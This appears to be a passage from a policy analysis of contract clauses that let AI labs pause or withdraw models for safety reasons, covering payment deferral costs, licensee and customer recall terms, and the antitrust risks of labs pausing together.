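Suppose an investor requires $60 billion of revenue over the preceding twelve months, measured on June 30, 2027. A lab earns $17 billion a quarter but sells nothing from January to March because of a pause. Its total on June 30 is $51 billion, so it misses the target. A 90-day extension would not help, because the total on September 30 still includes the empty quarter and is again $51 billion. The lab would have to wait until March 31, 2028 to reach $68 billion.

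The sample clause instead replaces the empty quarter with the average of the others. The total is then $68 billion on the original date, and the investor can still refuse to pay if sales were weak before or after the pause. Capacity milestones are simpler, because extending the deadline by the length of the pause usually gives the lab back the time it lost.

### Restart and disputes

Parties drafting a pause clause can't copy a complete restart test from AI regulation. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies when it may run again.

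O'Brien and colleagues recommend an extremely high bar for redeploying a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, with outside auditors and testers involved. The developer may have to retire the model permanently if it can't be fixed. A supplier's contract can require less. Under the sample clause, the reviewer checks that the lab has done the tests it promised, not that the model is safe. This discourages a lab from taking payment relief and then restarting without changing anything, but it doesn't make the reviewer responsible for the model.

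The lab's right to defer payments has to end at some point, even if the danger continues, because no supplier is likely to accept an open-ended delay. After the third deferred payment, the lab could stay paused at its own expense. Under the dispute clause, the lab pays what it deferred if the supplier wins, but it never has to run a model it considers dangerous while an arbitrator considers the case.

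### What a deferral costs

Suppose a lab defers three monthly payments of $1 billion, each for five years at 9% compounded annually. Each payment grows to $1 billion × 1.09⁵, or about $1.54 billion. The lab repays about $4.6 billion in total, of which about $1.6 billion is interest. The table shows the total repayment under other terms, including the 13% rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom during a "Breach Period".

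| Length of deferral | At 9% | At 13% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $3.3bn | $3.4bn |
| Three years | $3.9bn | $4.3bn |
| Five years | $4.6bn | $5.5bn |

A lab with plenty of cash should pay on time. If it kept the $3 billion and earned 4% on it, it would make about $0.65 billion over five years, far less than the interest it would owe. Anthropic, with roughly $249 billion after its share sale, would therefore have little use for this clause in late 2026. The clause would be more useful to OpenAI, or to Anthropic later if its reserves had shrunk.

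If the supplier resold the machines as in the earlier example, the lab would defer only $1.72 billion and repay about $2.6 billion.

The supplier's lenders may object even if the lab always pays in the end. The supplier has to repay them on schedule, so they want the lab's payments to be certain. If the supplier borrows the missing $3 billion at 8.5%, it owes about $4.5 billion after five years and keeps only about $0.1 billion of the lab's repayment, a poor reward for the risk that the lab goes bankrupt. If the supplier thought there was a 10% chance of getting nothing back, it would have to charge about 11.3% to expect the same return as a safe loan at 9%.

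Some equipment leases require the lessee to pay rent whatever happens, and the supplier's lenders may refuse to change this. In that case, the lab could arrange for a bank to pay the rent during a pause, and the lab would repay the bank later. The supplier and its lenders would receive every payment on time. The bank would take the risk that the lab fails to repay, and would presumably charge a fee for keeping the money available.

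A supplier would also charge for a right to skip payments entirely. If it expects a 20% chance that the lab will skip three monthly payments of $1 billion during a five-year contract, its expected loss is $600 million. Spread over the 60 payments, that is $10 million each, or 1% of the price. If the supplier can resell the machines for $1.6 billion and keep all of it, the expected loss falls to about 0.5% of the price.

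The supplier would probably ask for more, because the lab has a better idea of how likely a pause is and because the supplier might lose its resale income if the whole industry paused at once. Even so, a narrow right like this should cost much less than the premium of up to roughly 50% that Anthropic may have paid for short-term capacity.

### Paying for a delay in advance

Sharma proposes that boards model a 90-day delay before a launch, which would show whether a lab needs a safety pause clause. He wants the finance chief to consider the company's bills, its cash, its forecasts to investors and its executives' pay. Pay matters because managers whose bonuses depend on revenue lose money when they delay a launch. Sharma calls the 90 days "a stress test, not a universal standard", so a lab whose safety tests usually take six months should model a six-month delay.

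A lab could also keep money in reserve. Holding $3 billion would cost about $150 million a year if the lab raised the money at 9% and earned 4% on it. The lab would pay that even if it never paused, but it wouldn't need its supplier's agreement to set up the reserve.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could share the risk through a mutual fund, like the protection and indemnity clubs that shipowners use to pool large losses. The fund would cover part of a member's losses if it had to withdraw a model. If five labs each paid in $200 million a year, the fund would reach $3 billion in three years, enough for one lab's three payments. The fund would run out quickly if several members paused together. Members would also need rules against free riders, since a careless lab would be more likely to claim.

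No such fund appears to exist for AI labs, and one could raise competition concerns because rivals would be paying a company that stops selling a product.

### A version for a licensee

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require partners with access to a model's weights to comply when the developer restricts the model. No publicly disclosed contract term gives OpenAI this power over Microsoft. The AGI clause and the joint safety board were narrower.

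A proposed recall clause could read:

> The Developer may suspend the Licensee's use of a Model by giving notice of a serious safety risk. The Licensee shall stop serving the Model within 24 hours and shall not use it to train another model. The Developer shall apply the same restriction to its own products, unless the risk arises only from the Licensee's safeguards. The suspension ends after 60 days unless the Reviewer finds that the risk remains. The licence period and any minimum royalty shall adjust for the time lost. The Developer need not deliver a Model that it is withholding from its own customers for safety reasons.

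The licensee would mainly fear that the developer would use safety as a pretext to take its customers. The requirement to apply the same restriction to both companies reduces most of this risk, since the developer would lose sales too. But the developer could still recall an old model shortly before releasing a better one that the licence doesn't cover. The reviewer could check for this when deciding whether to extend the suspension.

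The last sentence covers a danger discovered before release, when the licensee might otherwise demand a copy.

### A version for customers

O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers write a "deployment correction clause" into their customer contracts, so that customers know in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. They also recommend that uptime guarantees exclude exceptional cases, because a lab that owes penalties for every hour offline may restore a dangerous model too soon.

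A clause broader than Anthropic's standard terms could read:

> We may restrict or withdraw a Model immediately if we reasonably believe that continued access creates a serious risk to anyone. We will offer a suitable substitute if we have one, and refund prepaid fees for service you cannot use. Your minimum spending commitment will fall in proportion. A withdrawal under this clause does not count against our uptime guarantee. If losing the Model could endanger someone, you must maintain a tested fallback.

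This gives customers more money back than the labs' standard terms do, but it takes away their claim for a breach. A large customer might want more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest service credits for individual subscribers and perhaps compensation for businesses' losses. Compensation would make withdrawing a model more expensive, so they advise developers to work out these costs before release. Sharma wants business customers to negotiate for notice when promised protections materially change and, where feasible, a right to leave.

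Hospitals and emergency services may need continued access when other customers lose it, but the clause shouldn't guarantee it. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping a dangerous model available to approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Without access, hospitals and emergency services would depend on their fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

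### When several labs pause together

A pause by one lab may only hand its customers to a rival, so researchers have proposed that labs stop together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023:

1. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it.
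3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step may conflict with Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to limit output, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses the risk of each.

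| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs promise each other to stop when a model fails a test | Considerable, because a court may see an agreement to limit output |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor and stops if any lab's model fails | Uncertain; objective tests and an independent auditor would help the labs' defence |
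| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | None for complying |

Felstead also sees a possible problem in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing with another project, but that project would have to agree to accept OpenAI's help, and a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement to limit output.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites a Supreme Court case in which engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe. The Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the antitrust laws. Labs could reply that they could not sell a safe product without a pause. Felstead notes that courts have sometimes declined to condemn cooperation automatically when an industry needs some of it for its product to exist.

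Four subscribers to AI services have already sued over the industry's response to Dario Amodei's September essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On September 18, the subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

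According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. A clause that lets one lab pause on its own evidence therefore avoids the main complaint in the lawsuit.

If a supplier's contracts with several labs made all of their pauses start together, a plaintiff could still argue that the labs had reached an agreement through the supplier. It would be safer to let each lab decide for itself whether to pause, and to count a rival's published test results only as evidence that a similar model might be dangerous. The contract could also grant relief when a law requires every lab to stop.

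Huamani reports that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations, and that Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broader exemption, which would allow a coordinated slowdown. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

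The idea has met strong resistance. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for exemptions a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead.

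Labs may not need an antitrust exemption for much of this work. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. One warns that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another suggests a standard-setting organisation. Such a body could perhaps publish a model pause clause for each lab to negotiate separately with its suppliers.

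Several of the experts recommend business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Labs could request one for a mutual-auditor scheme before signing anything. A favourable letter would make a government lawsuit unlikely, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing.
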